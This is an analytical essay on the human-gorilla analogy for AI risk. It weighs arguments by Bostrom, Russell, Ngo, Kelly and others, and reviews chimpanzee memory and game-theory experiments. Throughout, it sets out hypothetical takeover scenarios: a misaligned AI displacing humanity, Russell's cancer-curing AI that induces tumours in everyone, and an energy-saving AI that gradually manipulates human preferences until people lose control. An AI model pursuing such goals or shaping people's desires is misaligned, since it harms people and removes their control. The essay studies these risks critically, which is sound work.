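# Does AI have to surpass humans at everything to threaten them? The human-gorilla analogy

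## What does the comparison between humans and gorillas claim?

The human-gorilla analogy is an argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). A gorilla is much stronger than a person, yet the survival of gorillas depends mainly on whether people hunt them and clear their forests. Those who use the analogy attribute this to human brains, and infer that machines more intelligent than humans could one day hold the same position over humanity. Its best-known advocates are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Critics reply that software is not an animal, and that the analogy does not explain how an intelligent machine would get power over anyone.

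*Dominance* means one group's power to decide what happens to another, regardless of what the other wants. It need not involve harm, since humans dominate even the gorillas they protect. A *capability profile* is a list of how well an agent or group does at each of several abilities, such as lifting, remembering and planning. One group has *uniform superiority* over another if it is at least as good at every ability on the list and better at one or more. Humans dominate gorillas even though gorillas are stronger, so dominance does not require uniform superiority.

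Strength is not a very persuasive counterexample, though, because it is not a mental ability, and people who doubt that AI could threaten humanity usually point to mental tasks that AI does badly. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives a better example, a chimpanzee with a good short-term memory.

The *relevant capabilities* are those that decide who prevails when two groups' aims conflict. Horses are stronger than people and calculators are better at arithmetic, but neither ability would let them take over the world. Russell gives this reply to people who cite these examples as reasons not to worry about superhuman AI. A *decisive advantage* is a lead in relevant capabilities large enough to prevail against all opposition.

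### From Butler's horses to Russell's gorillas

The comparison is much older than the computer. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, quotes an 1863 letter by the novelist Samuel Butler. Butler noted that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and guessed that people would end up being to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he imagined a country that has banned machinery after a civil war. The winning side argues, in a passage Russell quotes at length, that people are building their own successors and will in time rank no higher beside them than "the beasts of the field" rank beside people. They expect bondage to machines to arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". The losing side replies that machines cannot be rivals because they are extra limbs outside the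 body.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, referred to the novel in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, saying that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a talk for BBC radio, Turing made a different animal comparison, saying that humans already face the theoretical possibility of being "superseded by the pig or the rat". People don't worry about this because pigs and rats have lived beside them for ages without growing much cleverer, but machines might improve quickly. Turing thought that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". His comparison concerns how quickly a rival improves, and he did not discuss what a cleverer rival would want.

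The preface to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) begins by observing that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains and owe their dominant position to them. Bostrom wrote that the fate of the gorillas "depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and that the fate of humanity would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence, his term for an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. The same passage mentions that humans have one advantage, which is that they make the first move.

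Russell gave the idea its name five years later. He writes that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and that today's gorillas would take a very negative view of the result if they could comment on it. He defines the *gorilla problem* as whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" once they share the Earth with machines much more intelligent than they are. A group could lose its supremacy and still run its own affairs. Russell believes that humans might keep both, and much of *Human Compatible* is a proposal for how.

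The AI researcher Richard Ngo restates the idea without gorillas in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He defends what he calls the *second species argument*, that AI more capable than humans could displace them as humans displaced other animals. Ngo is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), as AI that does about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks. He concedes that nobody can yet define general intelligence precisely, but says its signs include coping with many environments, picking up a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months instead of hours.

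In his report, Ngo writes that human intelligence has given people control of the world, and he expects AIs to eventually surpass them at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 reference page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart). This claim covers only the tasks that matter for control, so an AI could meet it and still be hopeless at many others.

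By 2026 the comparison was common. In September, the journalist Jonathan Cook wrote in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us* that a superintelligence would probably have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders, though he put most of the blame for humanity's troubles on billionaires (Cook, 2026). In November, the newsletter writer Rupert Cocke opened *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, an essay on AI and tariffs, with Bostrom's gorilla comparison. He added that gorillas would stand no chance if humans decided to annihilate them, because humans can coordinate (Cocke, 2026). By then, the writer Mike Brock had heard the animal comparison from so many podcast guests that he had published a complaint about it.

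The choice of animal affects how readers expect a dominant AI to behave. People keep horses and dogs and often look after them well, but they tread on ants without noticing. Humans are more intelligent than all of these animals, so the expectation comes from the writer's choice of example.

### The argument in premises

Stripped of the animals, the argument that these writers share looks like this:

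1. Humans dominate other animals because of their cognitive abilities.
2. AI may come to exceed humans in those abilities.
3. Such an AI may have aims that conflict with human aims.
4. So humans may lose control of their future to AI.

Published versions vary a good deal. The shortest comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that is scary. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) likes this as an intuition pump but calls it "very far from airtight logic". The AI Impacts version includes the claims that humans are dominant and that AI will take over the top cognitive position, but no claim about the AI's aims. It still concludes that humans will lose control and that the future will lose most of its value. The loss of value does not follow from those premises, because a future controlled by an AI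 that pursued exactly what people care about could be good.

Even without the premise about aims, it follows that if AI is better than humans at whatever gives humans their dominance, and is in a position to act on it, what happens to humans depends on what the AI does. Bostrom claims no more than this in his sentence about the gorillas. The premise about aims is needed to conclude that this dependence is a threat, since a patient under anaesthetic depends on the surgeon in the same way and usually welcomes it.

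The animal evidence mainly supports the claim about human dominance. Humans are physically unimpressive yet control the planet, and their minds are an obvious place to look for the reason. But "cognitive abilities" is a very broad phrase, and AI Impacts lists several objections on this score. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense, so intelligence does not reliably bring dominance among animals. A calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but does not dominate anyone. Human power may also come less from individual brains than from the ability to share and store information through culture and artifacts. Russell dismisses the calculator example when others raise it, but his dismissal and AI Impacts' objection are both fair, because both show the need to specify *which* abilities count.

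In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) objects that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which capacities would put people in the gorilla's place. Brock thinks anyone making the argument has to identify what the machine can do and then explain how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Brock is asking for the missing steps between the comparison and its conclusion, which could still be true, and it is hard to see how a defender could refuse to provide them.

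Evidence that AI will exceed humans at anything has to come from AI itself, because no fact about gorillas can show it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) views, argues that human ability is not a ceiling on AI progress and uses the board game Go as an example. It reports that within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go is a narrow skill, so the example shows how fast a machine can pass the human level in one entry of a capability profile, but not whether the same will happen across the relevant entries.

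The comparison between humans and gorillas shows almost nothing about what an AI would aim to do. Humans and gorillas come into conflict because both are living creatures that need land. Companies design AI to serve people, which has no parallel in the relationship between humans and gorillas. A reader could accept everything Bostrom says about gorillas and still hold that a well-designed machine would not come into conflict with its owners.

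Russell therefore supports this premise with a separate argument. An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Russell traces this danger to what he calls the King Midas problem. In Greek myth, Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. People cannot state their purposes completely, so a machine that pursues the stated purpose may wreck whatever they forgot to mention. Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. It reads the literature, finds millions of candidate compounds, and induces tumours in every living person because that is the quickest way to test them.

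Russell also doesn't expect anyone to give a machine the goal of taking over the world. He thinks profit or reduced energy use is more likely. In his account, a machine could get people to act differently by changing their circumstances with money, guns or hunger, but this is expensive and difficult for a computer. Changing what people expect and want is much easier for a machine that talks to them for hours a day and controls what they read. A machine told to save energy might, over time, persuade people to have fewer children. Humans would then lose control gradually and without a battle, much as Butler's anti-machinists feared.

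Russell thinks a solution to the King Midas problem would also solve the gorilla problem, because it would ensure that the machine never comes into conflict with humans, however capable it is. If he is right, the premise about the machine's aims is the one humans can influence most, and also the one on which the gorilla comparison is least informative.

Ngo divides this premise into two. The first part is that AGIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals. The second is that those goals will by default be misaligned, because human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. The division matters because a machine with no lasting goals of its own would hardly be a competitor. Ngo observes that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence. If AI systems lack any such drive, they resemble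 a second species less than they seem to. Ngo admits that his own arguments about AGI goals may rely too much on imagining machines as people.

Some critics reject the idea of AI as a species altogether. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both transformed society. They object that utopians and pessimists alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species", highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Their view loosely resembles the extra-limbs reply in *Erewhon*. Their disagreement with Ngo is largely about whether AI will become an agent with goals, which better evidence about apes would not resolve.

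### Possible, likely, fatal

People who use the gorilla analogy draw different conclusions from it. The mildest is that humans could lose control. Russell calls it "logically possible" that superintelligent machines could take over the world and subjugate or eliminate the human race. This is a weak claim, since it is also logically possible that pigs could supersede humans, an example Turing gave. Russell adds that if this possibility were all we knew, the only plausible response would be to curtail AI research, especially by banning human-level general-purpose AI. He strongly dislikes that option and thinks a ban would be hard to enforce, so he looks for the specific thing that could go wrong.

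A stronger conclusion is that loss of control is likely. Here every step needs a probability, and the probabilities multiply. Ngo's version has four steps: people build AIs much more intelligent than humans (A); those AIs are agents with large-scale goals (B); the goals are misaligned (C); and the AIs gain control of humanity's future (D). The chance that the whole argument holds is

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × P(D, given A, B and C).

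For example, if each of the four steps has an 80 percent chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 41 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it has about a 6 percent chance. Moderate disagreement about each step therefore produces a large disagreement about the conclusion. Ngo ranks his confidence in the steps without attaching numbers. He is most confident that people will build such AIs, then that misaligned ones would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about all four. The step about gaining control also depends, he says, on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well governments cooperate, whereas gorillas had no influence over anything comparable.

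Ngo also separates how likely the argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. He borrows an example from Russell in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. The message may be a hoax and the aliens may be friendly, but preparing would still be sensible. But if the probability of catastrophe were far below one percent, Ngo would suspect confusion in the underlying concepts and would want that cleared up before anyone started practical work on safety.

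Bensinger and colleagues draw the most severe conclusion: if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They argue that such an AI would very likely pursue goals, that the goals would very likely be wrong, and that building it with wrong goals would be lethal. They also think that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

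The severity of an outcome is separate from its probability. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10 percent, which is a fairly low probability of an extreme outcome. (In April 2024 Hinton put the existential risk at more than 50 percent, without the twenty-year limit.) Someone else might think loss of control very likely and extinction unlikely. The gorillas fit this second view better, since they have lost control of their future but still exist. Other species have gone extinct, as Russell points out, so the fate of animals doesn't show which outcome to expect from AI.

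Writers who reach different conclusions also define superintelligence differently. Bensinger and colleagues mean AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Bostrom's definition covers *virtually* all domains. In the passage about control, Ngo requires AI to surpass humans only at the tasks they use to keep control.

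## Must one mind be better at everything to count as more intelligent?

All of these definitions assume that it makes sense to rank a machine's mind against a human one. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, denies this in his essay for the magazine, *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). Audiences at his talks kept asking him whether AI would become so much smarter than people that humanity would go extinct. His first answer is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

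Kelly thinks most people picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals at the bottom, humans higher up and future machines above them. Biologists gave up the same picture of evolution long ago. Cockroaches and humans both come from about three billion years of unbroken reproduction, and neither is more evolved. Kelly says science has no measure that could rank animals such as a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. Each has its own set of abilities. He writes that a squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any human, but is dim in other ways.

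He expects the same of AI. Calculators already beat people at arithmetic and search engines beat them at storing text. He thinks future systems will exceed people in many more respects, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this to the industrial revolution. After 200 years, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, yet no single machine beats an average human at everything. Kelly argues that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

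This makes two separate claims. The first is that "smarter" has no clear meaning without a single scale, so nobody can call one mind smarter than another. The second is about what engineers can build, and it could be true even if "smarter" had a clear meaning.

### Russell's chimpanzee

Russell answers Kelly in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Scott Alexander reproduces in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. Russell notes that a machine might exceed humans on every relevant dimension, and then even Kelly would have to call it smarter. But Russell doesn't want to rely on such a strong assumption, so he points out that chimpanzees "probably have better short-term memory than humans", even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's standard, then, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which he thinks survive only because people allow it.

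The argument applies Kelly's standard to a case where the outcome is already known. If a mind counts as smarter only when it does better on every dimension, and a rival that isn't smarter in this sense is no threat, then humans are no threat to chimpanzees, because humans don't do better on every dimension. That conclusion is false, so at least one of the two assumptions is wrong. It doesn't matter much which one, because even if a defender of Kelly called "smarter than a chimpanzee" meaningless, chimpanzees would still depend on what people did with their forests.

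Russell refutes the claim that having no single scale of intelligence means there is no danger. He doesn't show that such a scale exists, and his argument doesn't need one. He also doesn't identify the abilities that put humans in charge. If chimpanzees recall digits better than humans and humans control them anyway, then digit recall was not decisive, but that rules out only one of many abilities.

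The comparison with chimpanzees also doesn't refute Kelly's engineering claim. If trade-offs made it impossible to combine the relevant capabilities in one machine, what happened to chimpanzees would not be evidence about AI. The human brain is some evidence against such a strict trade-off, since one brain can plan, talk and make tools. Kelly's comparison with industrial machines is also less reassuring than he intends. If machines can surpass people as a class when no single machine does, then many specialised AI systems might together have all the relevant capabilities, provided that something coordinated them.

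Russell is a little unfair to Kelly when he presents the remark about dimensions as an attempt to wipe away every worry about superintelligence "in a single stroke". Kelly offers it as one of five points. Another, which Russell's chimpanzee example doesn't address, is that progress requires more than intelligence, because experiments on living cells take days, months or years however clever the experimenter is.

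### Do chimpanzees have better short-term memory?

The evidence behind Russell's example comes mainly from an experiment that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University published in 2007. The best performer was Ayumu, a young chimpanzee whose mother, Ai, had learned to use Arabic numerals at age five. Matsuzawa describes the procedure in *Primate Memory*, a 2021 essay about his career. A few numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appear at scattered positions on a touch screen. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares cover them, and the player has to touch the squares in the ascending order of the hidden numerals. The shortest time is about as long as one human eye movement, so the player can't look at the numerals one by one.

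Inoue and Matsuzawa compared two chimpanzees, Ayumu and Ai, with nine humans. *The Chimp Challenge*, by Roberts and Quillinan, reports that Ayumu got about 80 percent of trials right however briefly the numerals appeared. Ai and the humans did worse as the time got shorter, scoring between 20 and 40 percent at 210 milliseconds.

Ai's score shows that the gap in these results was between Ayumu and everyone else, including his own mother. Matsuzawa does report that two other young chimpanzees also did much better than people. But a contemporary news item, Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, cautioned that Ayumu might just be an exceptional animal and that chimpanzees and people had similar scores overall. Elizabeth Brannon of Duke University said in it that she saw more similarity than difference between the species.

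Ayumu had also practised far more than the humans he was compared with. Roberts and Quillinan count 500 trials for the chimpanzees and 50 for the humans, and according to a post on the blog cogsci.nl, Ayumu trained in four sessions a day, five or six days a week. Silberberg and Kearns therefore trained two people on the task, with five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy (*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, 2009). In *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (2010), Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson report that two university students beat Ayumu by a wide margin after adequate practice. Cook and Wilson concluded that there was no evidence of superior spatial memory in chimpanzees. Jason Collins, who had believed the original claim, agrees in his blog post *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that it doesn't hold up.

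Matsuzawa accepts that people improve with practice but replies that none has ever matched Ayumu on nine numerals. In this harder test, the numerals stay on the screen until the player touches the lowest one, and white squares then cover the rest. Players can study the screen for as long as they like before that first touch. People typically need ten to twenty seconds, while Ayumu took about two-thirds of a second. At age five and a half, he still got more than 80 percent of these trials right, according to *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), which Matsuzawa co-wrote.

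Roberts and Quillinan looked for better human players by putting a version of the brief-display test online as a game. About 170 people played some 16,500 trials in a month. On five numerals, 66 of the strong players had a mean score within 5 percent of Ayumu's. But with nine numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, only 75 of 2,347 attempts succeeded, about 3 percent, and the best player succeeded on 18 percent. The online game was also easier than the original in one respect, because the numerals always ran from 1 upwards without gaps and players could sometimes work out a numeral by elimination. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that people are better at the task than the Kyoto results suggested, but still worse than chimpanzees.

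The disagreement is therefore partly about which version of the test matters. Practised people equal or beat Ayumu on five numerals, but nobody seems to have matched him on nine. Few people have probably trained for as long as he did, though, and a fair comparison would need some who had.

Another doubt is whether the test measures *working memory*, the short-term store that holds information while a person is using it. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed experiments and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items, give or take one, while adult humans can hold about seven, give or take two. That would put a chimpanzee level with a child of four or five. Read had first proposed the figure of two after studying how chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. This requires them to keep a nut, a hammer and an anvil in mind together,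 which is quite different from remembering what they glimpsed on a screen.

A 2019 study gave a somewhat higher estimate. Zoo chimpanzees searched for food in a set of containers and had to remember which ones they had already tried. Christoph Völter, quoted in SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, compares their performance on this task, which does not rely on long training, with that of seven-year-old children.

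Matsuzawa has never presented Ayumu's talent as a sign of general superiority. His review *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) reports that chimpanzees did worse than people at several other tasks, including imitation and matching information across senses. He suspects that the ancestors of humans lost a chimpanzee-like visual memory and gained language in exchange. One version of this idea is that people do badly because they automatically attach meanings to the numerals, which slows them down. Roberts and Quillinan tested this version by replacing the numerals with colours, arrows and arbitrary symbols. Players should have improved if meaning were the obstacle, but they got about 10 percent fewer symbols right. This result is suggestive at best, because the new symbols were also less familiar.

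So Russell's "probably" is too strong. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that at least one young chimpanzee, after very long practice, could take in and reproduce nine positions faster than any tested human. It is unsettled whether chimpanzees in general have this advantage, and adult humans do much better on broader measures of working memory.

### Chimpanzees at competitive games

Martin and colleagues report another possible advantage, which seems more relevant to conflict than recalling digits. They had pairs of chimpanzees play a simple game against each other on touch screens. Each player presses a left or right button without knowing the other's choice. The Matcher wins a reward if the two choices match, and the Mismatcher wins if they differ. A player's opponent can learn to exploit any habit in these choices.

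Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, gives an exact prediction for this game. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player is doing the best they can given what the other is doing. Suppose a match on the left gives the Matcher three times the reward of a match on the right. If the Mismatcher chose left and right equally often, the Matcher would always press left. The Mismatcher therefore has to press right more often, until both buttons give the Matcher the same average reward. If *p* is the Mismatcher's chance of pressing right, this happens when 3 × (1 − *p*) = *p*, so *p* is 0.75. The Mismatcher's behaviour has to change even though only the Matcher's rewards have changed.

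The chimpanzees played almost exactly as the theory predicted. Across three versions of the game, Mismatchers should have pressed right in 50, 75 and 80 percent of trials, and they did so in 50, 73 and 79 percent. Martin and colleagues then had two groups of people play the last version, 16 students in Japan and 12 men from the village of Bossou in Guinea. The people's choices differed from the prediction by 13.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees played many more trials, but they were still closer to the prediction when Martin and colleagues counted only the chimpanzees' first 400.

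The chimpanzees and humans played under different conditions. The six chimpanzees were mothers playing their own offspring for cubes of apple, and all had taken part in earlier laboratory studies. The students played for single yen. The men in Bossou played for sums that were large by local standards, but used bottle caps on a table instead of touch screens. Martin and colleagues doubt that such differences explain the whole gap, since the two human groups played alike and people in many other experiments deviate from equilibrium by similar amounts. Their evidence on why the chimpanzees did better is weaker. It suggests that chimpanzees adjust faster to an opponent's recent choices, but the analysis leaves out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which the animals almost always pressed the same side.

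The chimpanzees in the experiment also didn't play against humans, so the results don't show that a chimpanzee would beat a person. Playing close to equilibrium protects a player from exploitation, but a player beats a predictable opponent by departing from equilibrium to exploit the pattern. Martin and colleagues also point out that the humans had to play without talking. They expect humans to do better than other species in games that reward coordination, where language helps. Even if chimpanzees are slightly better at outguessing a single opponent, this has not given them any power over people.

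These experiments tested chimpanzees, mostly a few animals in one laboratory, and no gorillas, so they can't establish that gorillas are better than humans at any mental task. This doesn't affect Russell's reply, because any animal that humans dominate would serve as the counterexample. But anyone who says that humans control gorillas despite being worse than them at some mental task would need other evidence.

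The argument still needs an animal that beats humans at some mental task. If humans were at least as good as every other species at every such task, the comparison with animals could not show that partial superiority is enough for dominance. Kelly supplies an example that can replace Russell's. If squirrels really do remember thousands of acorns for years, they beat humans at one kind of memory, yet humans still decide what happens to the squirrels' trees. Bats, an example from Bostrom, interpret sonar better than people do, and they have no control over people either.

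### Adding up a capability profile

Anyone who says humans are smarter than chimpanzees must be weighting some abilities more than others. An example with invented scores out of ten shows how much the ranking depends on those weights.

| | Memory | Spatial search | Social learning | Planning | Toolmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Human | 5 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

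The chimpanzee is better at memory and the human at three other abilities, so neither is better at everything. If all five abilities count equally, the chimpanzee averages 3.0 and the human 7.2.

Now let memory carry a share *w* of the total weight, and divide the rest evenly among the other four abilities. On those four the chimpanzee averages 2.25 and the human 7.75, so the overall scores are

chimpanzee: 6*w* + 2.25(1 − *w*)

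human: 5*w* + 7.75(1 − *w*).

The human ranks higher as long as 5.5(1 − *w*) is greater than *w*, which is true when *w* is below 5.5/6.5, or about 85 percent. To rank the chimpanzee higher, someone would have to treat memory as more than 5.5 times as important as everything else combined.

Choosing what to put on the list has the same effect as choosing weights. If a researcher gave both species 23 memory tests and one test of each other ability, and counted all the tests equally, the chimpanzee would come out slightly ahead. With 22 memory tests, the two species would tie. The result also depends on dividing the remaining weight evenly among the other abilities. If only memory and spatial search counted, the chimpanzee would win with any weight on memory above zero, since the two species are equal on spatial search.

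The memory score is also the one that the experiments leave most in doubt. If Cook and Wilson are right and the chimpanzee deserves a 5 instead of a 6, the human is uniformly superior on this list and no choice of weights can put the chimpanzee ahead. The dispute about Ayumu hardly affects the human's place at the top, but it does affect whether this list can serve as an example of one species dominating another *without* uniform superiority.

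### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel would distrust the whole calculation. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they criticize what they call the linear model, which places every mind on a single line from less to more intelligent. Forecasts that AI will rise from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence usually rely on this model. Even the idea that intelligence might grow exponentially assumes that there is some quantity that grows.

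Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to using humans as the benchmark for intelligence, partly because people move the benchmark whenever a machine reaches it, as they did with chess. The benchmark also favours what humans happen to do well. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and nobody uses apes as the standard. To score a mind on one scale, a researcher would have to divide thinking into types of task, weight each type, measure performance and combine the results. They call any exact score produced this way "arbitrary and artificially precise", because an equally plausible choice of tasks and weights would give a very different number.

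Their deeper objection is that the number may not correspond to anything real. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But there are many goals and environments, and no natural way to count or weigh them. IQ tests don't solve this, because a high score may go with other abilities in humans, but that gives no reason to expect the same in a machine. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, and nobody takes that as proof that they match humans in general.

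In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Alexander defends the word "intelligence" by comparing it to "strength". The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and so on. Whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, because each might win at different things. "Strength" is still a useful word because different kinds of strength tend to go together. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. In the same way, Einstein is smarter than a toddler, but there may be no fact about whether he was smarter than Beethoven. Mental abilities also tend to go together, and Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance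 test.

These positions are closer than they look. Alexander doesn't claim an exact scale, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure. The invented table is consistent with both positions. The ranking of human and chimpanzee stays the same under a very wide range of weights, but the size of the gap changes with the weights chosen. If two profiles were closer together, a change in weights could easily reverse their ranking.

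They differ over whether the correlations carry over to machines. Alexander thinks they do, at least roughly. He points out that GPT-4 beats the older GPT-2 on both the verbal and math parts of the SAT, and he expects larger systems with more training data to improve at many things together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to mistakes that hardly any human would make. Both views could be right, since successive systems might improve at most things at once and still have a mix of strengths and weaknesses unlike any human's.

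If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, Kelly's readers have less reason to relax. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake shows only that a system has a blind spot. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may still be excellent at its job, just as people who fall for optical illusions can still see. Tests for human-like competence would be poor at spotting a system that is powerful in unfamiliar ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for AI to act just like a human before expecting it to exceed human ability may be caught off guard. Impressive results call for the same caution, because success at one kind of task doesn't prove competence at others.

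### Is any mind general?

François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, made a more mathematical objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that there is no general intelligence, only specialised intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems, so a method that does better on some must do worse on others. In his view, human intelligence is specialised for being human, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

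In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, accepts the theorem but denies that it has any bearing on the real world. He points out that "all possible problems" includes worlds with no pattern at all, where an observer who sees a thousand heads in a row learns nothing about the next toss. No method can do well in such a world, but the real world has patterns.

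He illustrates this with methods for predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased:

- A fixed rule always gives heads a 73 percent chance. This is perfect for one particular coin.
- Laplace's rule learns from experience. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).
- A human can also notice patterns in the order of the tosses, such as heads, tails, tails, repeated over and over.

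Suppose a coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, and 100 tosses have produced 7 heads. Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 8/102, or about 8 percent, while the fixed rule still gives 73 percent. If the coin instead lands heads 73 percent of the time, Laplace's rule starts at 50 percent and nearly matches the fixed rule within a couple of hundred tosses. So Laplace's rule does slightly worse with one coin and much better with most others. But it can't detect the repeating pattern and would settle on a one-third chance of heads, while a person would soon predict each toss with near certainty.

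Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general than others, meaning they do well in a wider range of real-world environments. He applies this to Chollet's animals, saying that the human brain solves a much broader problem than the octopus brain does, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't". People also learn to drive cars and fly aircraft, though human brains did not evolve for either.

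Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. It rules out a mind that is best at every conceivable problem, but worries about AI don't depend on such a mind. It doesn't prevent one mind from doing better than another in nearly every situation either will meet. For the same reason, it doesn't support Kelly's claim that a general-purpose mind must lose to specialists. The fixed rule does beat Laplace's rule on the coin that suits it best, but only slightly and only for a while.

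Yudkowsky's ordering is less useful for comparing real animals. The coin methods are easy to rank because they are all used for one task, prediction, and because each gives up very little to gain a lot. Chimpanzees and humans do many different tasks, and Yudkowsky calls his ordering informal and limits it to large differences. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that humans fail in most of the universe, including the deep sea, the Earth's crust and the centre of a star. The Moon is also a questionable example. A person without a spacesuit would die there about as quickly as an octopus, and no single brain designed the spacesuit or the rocket. The Moon landing relied on knowledge that many people had built up and passed on, so it may be better evidence of social learning than of how general one human mind is.

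### Mansions and shacks

In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) explains that by "more intelligent" he just means better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He agrees that intelligence has many dimensions but doesn't see why that should prevent comparison, since a mansion can be better than a shack even though houses also differ in many ways. Readers who dislike the word "intelligence" can substitute the list of abilities.

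The house example works because nearly everyone who needs somewhere to live would weigh space, warmth and plumbing in roughly similar ways. The mansion can be better than the shack even if it costs more to heat and takes longer to clean. There might be no clear answer for two ordinary houses of similar quality, and the shack might be better for another purpose, such as hiding from the police. Knowing the purpose therefore makes a single scale less necessary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no weighting is correct for intelligence in general, but the weights are less arbitrary once someone specifies what the abilities are for.

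The argument about AI concerns the abilities that would help it prevail over humans if their aims conflicted. Carlsmith's argument therefore requires AI to outperform the best humans only at *some* set of tasks that bring significant power. He suggests scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system could meet this condition and still be worse than a squirrel at tasks that don't bring such power, such as finding acorns.

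## Which abilities gave humans control over other apes?

Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power comes from thinking about modern societies. Human evolution offers a partial check on the list, because humans gained control over other apes. However, researchers disagree about which human abilities were responsible.

One explanation is individual brainpower. Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes, which may let each person remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* describes a version of this idea called the "cognitive niche", in which humans cope with more environments than other animals do, mainly by thinking.

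The other explanation is *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. On this account, people can build boats and bake bread because earlier people worked out how and passed it on through language, imitation and cooperation. The psychologist Michael Tomasello credits the idea to his Soviet predecessor Lev Vygotsky. Tomasello (2007) attributes the difference in human thinking to the ability to learn through other people and their artifacts, and to work with other people, rather than to "more individual brainpower."

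### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

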